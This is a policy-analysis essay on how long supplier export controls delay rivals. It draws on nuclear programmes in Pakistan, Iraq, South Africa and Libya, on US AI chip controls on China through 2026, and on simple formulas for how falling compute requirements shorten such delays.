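When a supplier refuses to sell something, the buyer can look for another seller, make the item at home or switch to a technical route that doesn't need it. The delay is roughly the time that the quickest of these takes:

$$\text{delay} \approx \min(t_{\text{another seller}},\ t_{\text{home production}},\ t_{\text{another route}})$$

This applies only if the rest of the programme is waiting for the item. Engineers can work around many refusals at the same time, so the delays do not add up. That is one reason 300 American protests over sales to Pakistan seem to have delayed its weapons programme by only about a year.

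Complete plants were the hardest thing to replace. Few companies could build a reprocessing plant, and making one at home meant mastering hundreds of components. Pakistan's plutonium route was delayed by five to twenty years, though the French refusal caused only part of that. By Union Carbide's estimate, keeping centrifuge designs secret would have delayed a country with strong or middling industry by three to five years. Refusals to supply parts delayed Pakistan by about a year and South Africa by less. These estimates have different weaknesses, so their order is more reliable than the figures.

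Suppliers' refusals delayed a country longer if its industry was too weak to make the goods itself. South Africa's engineers could make or develop what they could not buy, while Libya could only wait for its one seller.

Programmes kept going by using substitutes not covered by supplier controls, but these could work poorly, as electromagnetic separation did for Iraq. Controls on better methods can therefore cause a delay, even if they never block a shipment, by pushing a programme towards a worse method.

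Stolen know-how saved weapons programmes the most time. After Khan stole the Dutch centrifuge plans, suppliers could only refuse to sell Pakistan the parts, and their controls on parts were the weakest.

Khan later became a seller himself, and may have saved North Korea three to five years on enrichment. That is at least as long as the controls probably delayed any of the three uranium programmes in the table. Iran bought from the same network but gained little or nothing. A second seller can therefore undo most of what the controls achieved, but only if the buyer can use the goods.

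All three ways around a refusal also tend to get faster over time, as machine tools improve, more firms learn to make precise parts, and published research fills gaps in a design. This trend is the strongest part of Kemp's case. A control that delays a buyer by three years in one decade may cause a delay of only one year in the next, unless suppliers find something else to withhold.

### What outside powers did with the time

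Outside powers seldom had a plan for the time they gained. Even the war that ended Iraq's programme was about Kuwait.

Israel and the United States have since attacked Iran's nuclear programme deliberately, in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026), published ten days into the second campaign, said that strikes could set the programme back but that Iran would still have its expertise, and probably the key materials for a bomb, after the war. The association opposed the official case for the war, so it had a reason to play down the results, but its point about expertise is hard to dispute. Iraqi engineers also kept their expertise after 1991, and years of inspections and sanctions stopped them from using it.

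Libya is the clearest example of bargaining, since Gaddafi gave up his programme largely to end his isolation. Petrovics, in *The Right Tool for the Job*, examined policies towards countries seeking nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012. The study found that bargaining of this general kind, through offers of lasting cooperation, did the most to make governments cut back their programmes, while coercion carried the greatest risk of making them speed up.

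That result probably overstates how well cooperation works, because governments are likely to offer it to countries that already seem willing to deal and to threaten those that do not. Petrovics also counts even small steps away from a weapon as success. Libya is mixed evidence for cooperation, because years of sanctions helped to create its interest in a deal.

In South Africa, the political changes that led to disarmament came roughly a decade after the nuclear delay had ended. Suppliers could not have timed their controls to fit these changes, because nobody could predict when they would happen.

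Suppliers also used the time to write better rules, but they were slow. Sixteen years passed between Britain's discovery of the inverter loophole and the 1992 dual-use list. That list and Resolution 1540 came too late to affect the programmes that prompted them, though they made buying harder for later buyers.

Pakistan's case is the most discouraging. The United States had years of warning about Kahuta and proposals for using that time, but it rejected the proposals and later gave Afghanistan priority over stopping Pakistan's weapons programme.

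### Did the delay change the outcome?

If each programme had moved at the speed estimated for it without controls, the outcome in Pakistan would probably have been much the same, because the State Department had given up on reversing the enrichment programme before Pakistan could have had enough HEU even at that speed. South Africa would have had its material a couple of years earlier and would still have kept it for about a decade before disarming.

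Without the sanctions, Libya would have received its first centrifuges around 1993 instead of 1997. Iran took nineteen years to get from its first drawings and parts to a working cascade, and at that pace Libya would still have been far from a bomb in 2003. The sanctions mattered more as something to bargain over than as a cause of delay.

Iraq is the one case where the delay may have been decisive. Without controls, it would have had a roughly even chance of having enough HEU for a bomb by January 1991, when the allies attacked. However, Hymans argues that Iraq's programme "had already crumbled from within", which implies that it would have failed without controls too. Iraq already had the uranium in its reactor fuel but had recovered none of it after five months, which supports his view. But its centrifuge team moved quickly once German experts were willing to help, so access to suppliers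 seems to have mattered as well. The delay probably made a difference, but confidence in this judgement is low.

A delay can change the outcome even if nobody planned to use it, because governments reconsider. The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch studies these later decisions in her book *Nuclear Decisions* (2023). According to the Arms Control Association's *July/August 2024 Books of Note* (2024), the path from a first choice about nuclear weapons to their deployment can be halting and involve many further decisions. A programme can speed up or be reversed depending on how much autonomy the nuclear agency has and how far the military is involved. The Keck Center adds that experts in scientific and military organisations can sometimes change a leader's mind, and that international conditions alter the costs.

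This points to a secondary effect of supplier controls. By making a programme longer, they give a government more chances to drop it, and other countries more chances to stop it. Hymans's durations allow a rough estimate of how much that is worth. The ten programmes that began after 1970 ran for 159 years in total, counting Iran's up to 2011. Six of them ended without a bomb, or about 3.8% for each year of work. At that rate, the chance that a programme would end during a three-year delay is:

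$$1 - (1 - 0.038)^3 \approx 11\%$$

So a three-year delay would prevent a bomb about 11% of the time. This estimate is crude because it is based on only six programmes that ended, including Iraq's, which ended through war, and Syria's, which ended after an Israeli air strike. It also assumes that a programme is equally likely to end in any year. A government close to success may be less willing to stop, in which case 11% is too high.

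The calculation is more useful for comparing two ways to improve the odds. Doubling the delay to six years would raise the chance to about 21%. Doubling the yearly chance that the programme ends, for example through better bargaining or inspections, would have almost exactly the same effect with the delay still at three years.

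## AI chip controls on China since 2022

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The stated aim, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), is to limit China's access to these chips, its ability to produce them and the AI it can build with them. The controls delayed China's first legal purchases of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, by about two years. They have probably delayed Chinese AI models by only a few months, partly because Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in other countries until November 2026.

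### Why a few countries can control AI chips

Developers train and run AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs most GPUs used for AI, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. The main HBM suppliers are the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung.

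Making such chips requires lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch government does not let it sell EUV machines to China. *Balancing the Ledger*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that this should in principle stop China from making chips at the two- and three-nanometre nodes, the newest generations of manufacturing. ASML can still sell China many older machines.

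According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, only the United States and a few democratic allies produce advanced chips and many key inputs. Washington can therefore control the trade if a few governments cooperate, and it has negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their rules on chipmaking machines.

The United States can also restrict sales by foreign companies without their governments' agreement. Under the foreign direct product rule, a company outside the United States may need an American licence to sell a product made with American technology, software or equipment, which almost all advanced chip factories use. In 2020 the United States used this rule to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company.

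### Chips redesigned to fit the rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, released the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. A law firm's summary on JD Supra describes the rule as aimed at China's sourcing, production and development of semiconductors. AI chips are dual-use items with many harmless customers, so BIS defined the restricted chips by performance.

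The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 because they combined high computing performance with fast links to other chips. Developers need fast links to make thousands of chips work together on one model. Nvidia slowed the links, from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second according to the Congressional Research Service, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

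BIS closed this gap a year later. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* explains that the rule of 17 October 2023 dropped link speed as a test. The rule restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new threshold for performance density, meaning performance relative to chip size. It also required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, so that Chinese firms could not buy through foreign subsidiaries.

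In November 2023 Nvidia announced the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, which made it poor for training models but good for running them. BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* announced revisions in April 2024, and BIS made much larger changes on 2 December. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, the December rules restricted high-bandwidth memory for all of China for the first time and covered more chipmaking machines. BIS also added 140 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which names foreign firms that can receive certain American goods only under licence.

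| Nvidia chip | Position for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800, H800 | Made for China after October 2022, restricted from late 2023 |
| H20 | Made for China in late 2023, restricted in spring 2025, approved for sale that August |
| H200 | Barred until December 2025, licensed case by case from January 2026, no longer shipped by November 2026 |
| Blackwell, Rubin | Barred throughout |

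Nvidia designed chips to fall just below the control thresholds, whereas in the nuclear cases it was buyers who looked for goods just below the listed specifications. Chinese firms have also designed chips this way. The Congressional Research Service cites a report that the memory maker CXMT recalculated the features of its chips to fall below the 2022 thresholds. Nvidia's A800 and H800 stayed legal to sell to China for about a year and the H20 for about a year and a half, so BIS closed these gaps faster than Britain closed its inverter loophole. But leading AI developers replace their models within months, so even a year's delay is long.

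### The diffusion rule and the H200 decision

On 15 January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Under the rule, the United States and 18 partners could buy advanced chips freely, most other countries faced limits on the total computing power they could import, and BIS would normally refuse sales to China, Russia and North Korea. The rule was also meant to stop Chinese firms from renting restricted chips in other countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

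The new administration used the controls partly for bargaining. In spring 2025 it required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July it lifted a new restriction on chip-design software after China agreed to resume exports of rare earth magnets. In August it approved H20 sales on condition that the government received 15% of the proceeds, although the Congressional Research Service notes that American law forbids BIS to charge fees for export licences. China then raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

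In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the terms that BIS adopted in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers, and the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States and were subject to a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

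*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May BIS had cleared nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers under these terms, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. None had shipped by that date. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

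Much of the remaining obstacle came from the Chinese government, which restricted H200 imports because it wanted its technology companies to use Chinese processors. Financial Express repeats a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If those chips made up the whole $2.4 billion, they would have cost $4,000 each, a fraction of the normal price. Either most of them were sold at another time or recorded elsewhere, or the count is wrong.

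Estimates of how long American supplier controls delayed China should exclude the time that H200s spent in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval, because the Chinese government caused that delay.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, send its data over the internet and receive a trained model. The controls of 2022 and 2023 covered shipments of chips, so such rentals were generally legal.

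In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. The claim is unverified, but if it is true, some of China's best models were built largely without the chips that China can buy legally.

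In October 2023, BIS asked for public comments on the risk from rented computing. The diffusion rule would have dealt with it, but BIS did not have a working rule until 16 November 2026, more than three years after it first raised the problem. Under this rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone who ships restricted chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the data centre will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers chips already in place if the operator later starts renting them out in this way.

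The threshold is the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is small compared with the 10,000 H200s that some Chinese firms have each bought. A developer could still rent several groups of chips below the threshold from separate data centres. These would be enough to run many models, but training a single large model across separate sites is much harder.

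The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of diversion. It came into force on 19 November, but data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule's effect will therefore not be visible before February 2027.

One forecast suggests that the rented supply was much larger than the legal supply. The investment bank Jefferies expected the new rules to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to China were less than $10 billion a year. Part of the forecast loss probably comes from the new licences for the five countries, so the forecast is only a rough guide to Chinese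 demand. Nvidia expected no loss, because other customers were waiting for the chips.

### Smuggling, front companies and stockpiles

Smuggled chips are much harder to count than licensed ones, because everyone involved has a reason to hide them. The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, which faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, after the case had become a political scandal.

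The Entity List names particular firms, so an unlisted firm can buy on behalf of a listed one, a weakness that would have been familiar to Khan's suppliers. In September 2025 BIS listed several Chinese companies that it accused of supplying controlled machines to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Even among the roughly two dozen Chinese firms approved to handle H200s, some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military, according to Lau and colleagues' summary of a New York Times investigation.

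Chinese firms also stockpiled chips before controls took effect. New controls take months to prepare, and the Congressional Research Service warns that signs of a coming rule give buyers time to stockpile chips and chipmaking machines. China's conditions for approving an Nvidia merger in 2020 require the company to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs. A stockpile delays a control's effect, but it loses value each year because chips quickly become outdated.

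Enforcement is difficult because BIS has few ways to find out where a chip goes after its sale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes that the controls depend on abilities they do not themselves provide, including checking who is using a chip, noticing diversion through other countries and stopping buyers from combining weaker chips.

Congress has been working on a partial remedy, the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible, but at the end of November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its chip-location software.

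Two other bills would extend the controls. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips. The Match Act would instruct American officials to negotiate with allies over chipmaking machines, and then to impose controls on foreign firms directly. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) records China's objections in July, when the three measures moved towards inclusion in the annual defence bill. In November, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the measures had support in both parties, though the administration had not endorsed them.

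Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include all three in the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. Negotiators had softened the Match Act slightly. An earlier draft would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the new version would let them do so with American permission.

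### What China makes itself

Huawei designs the Ascend series, the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. BIS concluded in May 2025 that Huawei had violated American controls in developing these chips, and warned companies in any country against using them. Some experts cited by the Congressional Research Service say the factories making Ascend chips had been reported to BIS but never added to the Entity List.

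Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes or what share of them work (the yield), so outsiders can only estimate its capacity. Both numbers matter more than whether Huawei can make a good chip at all. Similarly, Iraq had a modern centrifuge spinning in 1990 but was still years from a working enrichment plant.

Lithography limits China's chip output because, without EUV machines, its factories have to use older deep ultraviolet machines and expose each layer several times to get fine enough patterns. This takes longer and gives more chances for error, which lowers the yield. China can still buy a good deal of older equipment. According to Eastland, ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Factories can also get around the lack of better machines by joining several less advanced chips in one package, at some loss of efficiency.

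Memory may be an even tighter limit. In 2025 China pressed the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which it would have had little reason to do if Chinese firms could make enough. CXMT, which leads the Chinese effort to produce HBM, was not on the Entity List as of September 2025, so it could still buy some American chipmaking equipment. A similar gap let Pakistan buy centrifuge parts when the trigger list covered complete plants but not those parts.

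Chinese developers' behaviour also suggests that Huawei cannot meet their needs. They rented large amounts of foreign computing power, and several bought H200s as soon as Washington and Beijing let them. Beijing's refusal of most H200s suggests the opposite, though the government may have accepted a shortage to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers.

### Three different gaps

People who argue about whether the controls work often have different gaps in mind. They may mean the gap between the best chips each country can buy, the gap in total computing power, or the gap in what each country's AI models can do. The controls affect the gap in chips most directly.

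Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, compared the performance of controlled and uncontrolled chips. The controlled ones were 23.6 times as powerful, but the recent change in policy reduced this to 3.54 times. The change is presumably the H200 decision, because the H200 is roughly that much stronger than the H20. They also found that the performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips, in a type of arithmetic common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years. This allows a rough conversion of the gap into time:

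$$\log_2(23.6) \times 1.43 \approx 6.5 \text{ years}, \qquad \log_2(3.54) \times 1.43 \approx 2.6 \text{ years}$$

Before the decision, the best chip China could legally buy was about six and a half years of progress behind the best one in existence, measured by peak arithmetic speed. That measure exaggerates the handicap because the H20's fast memory made it much more useful for running models than its arithmetic speed alone would indicate. A buyer can also make up for weak chips by using more of them, which takes more money and electricity.

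The total amount of computing power a country has is therefore more important than the quality of each chip. Reliable totals for China are scarce because nobody knows the number of smuggled or Chinese-made chips. The estimate for rented computing at least makes it possible to work out what the November rule could achieve. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the doubling time of large AI models' demand for computing at 6 to 10 months. If China lost a quarter of its computing power and the rest grew at that pace, it would be back at its old level after:

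$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{0.75}\right) \times 6 \approx 2.5 \text{ months}, \qquad \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{0.75}\right) \times 10 \approx 4 \text{ months}$$

The recovery would take longer if the other controls slowed the growth of China's remaining supply. It would also take longer for a developer that rented most of its chips, rather than the national average of a quarter. But the rule probably wouldn't cut off all rented computing, which would shorten the recovery.

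The most useful measurement of capability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Most leading American models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the parameters private, while many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

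These figures cover hacking and related skills, so they don't measure the gap between American and Chinese AI in general. They also compare release dates, so they understate the gap if American developers test their models for longer before releasing them.

The gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the task. In a later test, AISI and its American counterpart jointly evaluated Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser, measuring how far it got towards a working attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but could not manage the hardest levels and was far behind the leading American models, which averaged about 76%.

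The Decoder suggests that this may be due to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation cheaply copies what the stronger model does well on familiar tasks, but the copy may do worse on problems that need longer and more original work. If so, ordinary tests make Chinese models look closer to the leading models than they are.

### Do the controls work?

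Supporters say the controls already hold China back. McGuire (2025), who helped develop the policy at the White House and the State Department, told a House subcommittee that controls on chips and chipmaking machines were among the most powerful tools the United States had in its technological competition with China. CSIS also sees a significant effect on the Chinese chip industry, despite imperfect rules. McGuire was defending his own work, but Chinese developers' use of rented chips in South-East Asia supports his claim. They would hardly have rented so many if they could get enough at home.

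Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail, because smuggling is widespread and developers can get more out of each chip with better methods. It accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but says DeepSeek still released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. However, DeepSeek used H800s, which China could buy legally for about a year and which differed from the restricted H100 mainly in having slower links between chips. Its success is therefore better evidence of what a capable team could do with nearly the best chips of the time than of what a team could do without them.

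Another objection is that the controls push China to build its own industry sooner. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this argument when he lobbied for the H200 decision. Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales at stake, but Beijing's preference for Chinese processors over H200s gives his argument some support. However, China adopted a policy in 2014, eight years before the main controls began, that aimed for a world-leading chip industry by 2030. It was already trying to replace foreign suppliers, and would probably have favoured its own chipmakers eventually without the controls. The controls may have sped this up, though nobody can observe by how much.

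It may also be too early to judge the controls by their effect so far. They have never closed all the main routes at once. China could buy the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 for much of the time after that, and its developers could rent restricted chips abroad until November 2026. HBM was unrestricted until the end of 2024. Controls on machines also act slowly, because a factory can keep using the equipment it already has. The existing evidence is about a partial, frequently changed embargo, and a consistent one could have a larger effect.

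### How long the controls have delayed Chinese AI

As with Libya's first centrifuges, the clearest estimate comes from an early milestone, here the first legal delivery of H200s. Nvidia began shipping the H200 to other customers around the middle of 2024, and Chinese companies would presumably have bought it then. The United States allowed sales in January 2026, and the first licensed chips shipped between May and October of that year:

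$$2026.0 - 2024.5 = 1.5 \text{ years}, \qquad 2026.8 - 2024.5 = 2.3 \text{ years}$$

The estimated delay is one and a half to two and a third years, with a best guess of just under two because Beijing's reluctance probably caused some of the wait in 2026. Confidence in this range is perhaps 80%, because both dates are well documented. But the estimate covers only the legal route. A developer that rented Blackwells in the meantime had better chips than the H200 and may not have been delayed at all.

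A fixed level of AI capability is the more important milestone. AISI measured the Chinese gap at 4 to 10 months over 2025 and 2026. Some of that gap would exist even without the controls, because Chinese developers often follow methods that American ones tried first. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data showing that open-weight models in general trail closed ones by 4 to 8 months, almost the same as the gap for the two Chinese models. If open-weight developers everywhere trail by that much, the controls may explain none of the Chinese gap, but the comparison is a poor test of this because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

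A reasonable guess is that without controls, Chinese developers would have been between zero and four months behind:

$$4 - 4 = 0 \text{ months}, \qquad 10 - 0 = 10 \text{ months}$$

The controls have therefore delayed China's AI capability by an estimated zero to ten months, with a best guess of about four. Confidence in the range is about 55%, lower than for Pakistan or South Africa, and confidence in the best guess is low. The gap that would exist without the controls is a guess, and the observed gap covers only one kind of task. The Kimi K3 result suggests that the delay could be longer than ten months for the hardest work.

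| Measure | Size | Equivalent in time |
|---|---|---|
| Best legal chip before the H200 decision | 23.6 times weaker | About 6.5 years of chip progress |
| Best legal chip after it | 3.54 times weaker | About 2.6 years of chip progress |
| First licensed H200 shipments | | 1.5 to 2.3 years late |
| Rented computing, if the November rule ends it | A quarter of China's total | 2.5 to 4 months of growth |
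| Observed gap on cyber tasks, 2025–26 | | 4 to 10 months |
| Part of that gap due to controls | | 0 to 10 months, best guess 4 |

The delay shrinks at each step from chips to models because developers gain more ways around a shortage. They can buy weaker chips in larger numbers, rent better ones or learn from a competitor's model. They can also train more efficiently, which reduces the computing power they need.

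The gap on cyber tasks narrowed between 2025 and 2026. We would expect the gap to have widened if the controls had been taking steadily more computing power away from Chinese developers. Growing use of rented chips could explain why it did not. If so, the gap should start to widen again during 2027, provided BIS enforces the November rule.

The capability estimate also leaves out the controls' effect on how widely a country can use its models, which may be larger. Developers need computing power both to train a model and to run it each time someone uses it. A country with too few chips might match a rival's model within months but still be unable to run its own for as many people, or on as many tasks at once. Tests of a single model's ability do not measure this effect. The H20 sales weakened it, since that chip was best at running models.

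## How falling compute requirements shorten a delay

Chip controls limit how much computing power a developer has, but the amount needed to reach any given level of AI ability falls every year. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and the rest from better methods.

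Because compute requirements fall over time, a control that cuts a developer's computing power to a tenth may delay it by only six to fifteen months. If the technology did not improve and domestic production grew slowly, the same cut could cause a delay of more than twelve years.

### A formula for the delay

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Suppose a developer needs *K* times as much of it as it has today to reach a fixed capability, meaning a set level of AI ability and not a position relative to the best current model. Each year better methods divide the requirement by *g*, and the developer's own compute grows by a factor of *h*. The shortfall therefore shrinks by a factor of *g* × *h* a year. If a control leaves the developer with only 1/*d* of the compute it would have had, the shortfall starts out *d* times larger:

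$$t_{\text{without}} = \frac{\ln K}{\ln g + \ln h}, \qquad t_{\text{with}} = \frac{\ln K + \ln d}{\ln g + \ln h}$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the delay:

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln d}{\ln g + \ln h}$$

*K* drops out, so the delay is the same for a capability one year away as for one five years away. If the control cuts compute tenfold, the developer's compute doubles every year and the requirement falls threefold:

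$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3 + \ln 2} \approx 1.29 \text{ years} \approx 15 \text{ months}$$

All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows the true *d* for China, and doubling every year is slow for a leading developer. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in compute per dollar at about 1.5 times a year and in hardware spending at about 2.5 times, or 3.75 times combined. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about 5 times a year. At that pace, the fifteen months would shrink to ten.

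Some controls slow the growth of compute instead of cutting its level. Restrictions on chipmaking machines work this way, and so does a ban on chip sales at first, since buyers keep the chips they already have. If growth falls from *h* to *h′*, the delay is a fixed fraction of *T*, the time the developer would have had to wait anyway:

$$\text{delay} = T \times \frac{\ln h - \ln h'}{\ln g + \ln h'}$$

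The table applies both formulas to a developer whose compute would otherwise double every year.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed (*g*) | Delay from a tenfold cut | Added to the wait if growth slows from 2 to 1.5 times a year | Added to the wait if growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*g* = 1) | 3.3 years | 71% | Never gets there |
| 3 times | 15 months | 19% | 63% |
| 6 times | 11 months | 13% | 39% |
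| 16 times | 8 months | 9% | 25% |
| 60 times | 6 months | 6% | 17% |

Slowing the growth of a developer's compute adds little delay if the developer is already close to the capability. If compute requirements fall threefold a year (*g* = 3), slowing growth from 2 to 1.5 times a year adds about two months to a one-year wait and almost a year to a five-year wait. Even if its compute stops growing, the developer will eventually reach the capability as long as methods keep improving.

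In a static technology *g* is 1, and a buyer can make up for a cut only by building more capacity at home. If that capacity grows 20% a year, a tenfold cut takes a long time to overcome:

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.2} \approx 12.6 \text{ years}$$

Better methods explain only part of the difference between this and fifteen months. Much of it comes from slow growth in capacity, since the static case takes 3.3 years when capacity doubles every year. But better methods also shorten the delay that slow growth causes. At *g* = 3, a developer whose compute grows only 20% a year is delayed by less than two years.

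The earlier estimate for the November 2026 rule on rented computing did not account for better methods. It put the loss of a quarter of China's computing power at 2.5 to 4 months of growth. With *g* = 3, the formula gives a delay to a fixed capability of only 1.4 to 1.8 months. The same formula also gives the loss of compute implied by a delay. If the controls have delayed Chinese AI by four months, the best guess so far, they have cut Chinese developers' training compute by about 45% at *g* = 3, or by just under 70% at *g* = 16.

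### How fast the requirement falls

The most widely used figure for *g* is 3. In 2024 Anson Ho and others studied 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. They looked only at pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of general text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this with similar findings that the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months and that the price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year, after allowing for cheaper chips.

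Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had newer models to work with. Most AI tests become too easy within a year or two, so the team combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed a simple relationship between capability *C* and training compute *F*:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods. The team estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share their methods and differ mainly in compute. They put *k* at 0.168 and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the best models, which gives:

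$$g = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Each family has only four models, and the result depends heavily on *k*. Compute requirements fall by a factor of four or five a year in two of the families and by a factor of twenty in the third, for reasons the team could not explain. The confidence intervals for the three families together run from 1 to 50. Given that range alone, a tenfold cut could cause a delay of anywhere from six months to more than three years.

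MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does not assume a relationship between compute and capability. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a series of score levels on an index of ten tests, the analysis finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and fits a line through them. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall in required compute per year. An average weighted towards the levels the analyst trusted most is about 60-fold.

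Estimates of how fast compute requirements fall range from 2 to about 30,000 times a year across individual capability levels, so the method is fragile. The highest rate comes from a level that Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first to reach. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute, by outside estimates. The rate is so high because Grok 3 used a lot of compute for its ability, not because methods improved that much in a week.

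Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, raised this kind of objection in the comments on MIRI's post. He first argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and one large Llama model, but withdrew the claim after the analyst reran the numbers without them and got 16 and 44. He still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on popular tests. He agreed, however, that 3 was too low for developers who are catching up. The analyst forecast that the compute needed to reach one particular score would fall by a factor of 20 by September 2026, and Shah forecast a factor of about 13.

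The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. MIRI's analysis measures catching up, or how fast compute requirements fall for others once one developer has reached a given level. Followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's output. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew had been trained that way, because the stronger model's compute could distort the link they were measuring between a model's capability and its own training compute. Their main figure describes the rate of progress among the best models, which may differ from the rate of catching up. *GATE* (2025) notes that methods may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they produce new ones. The 2024 estimate also leaves out the large recent gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

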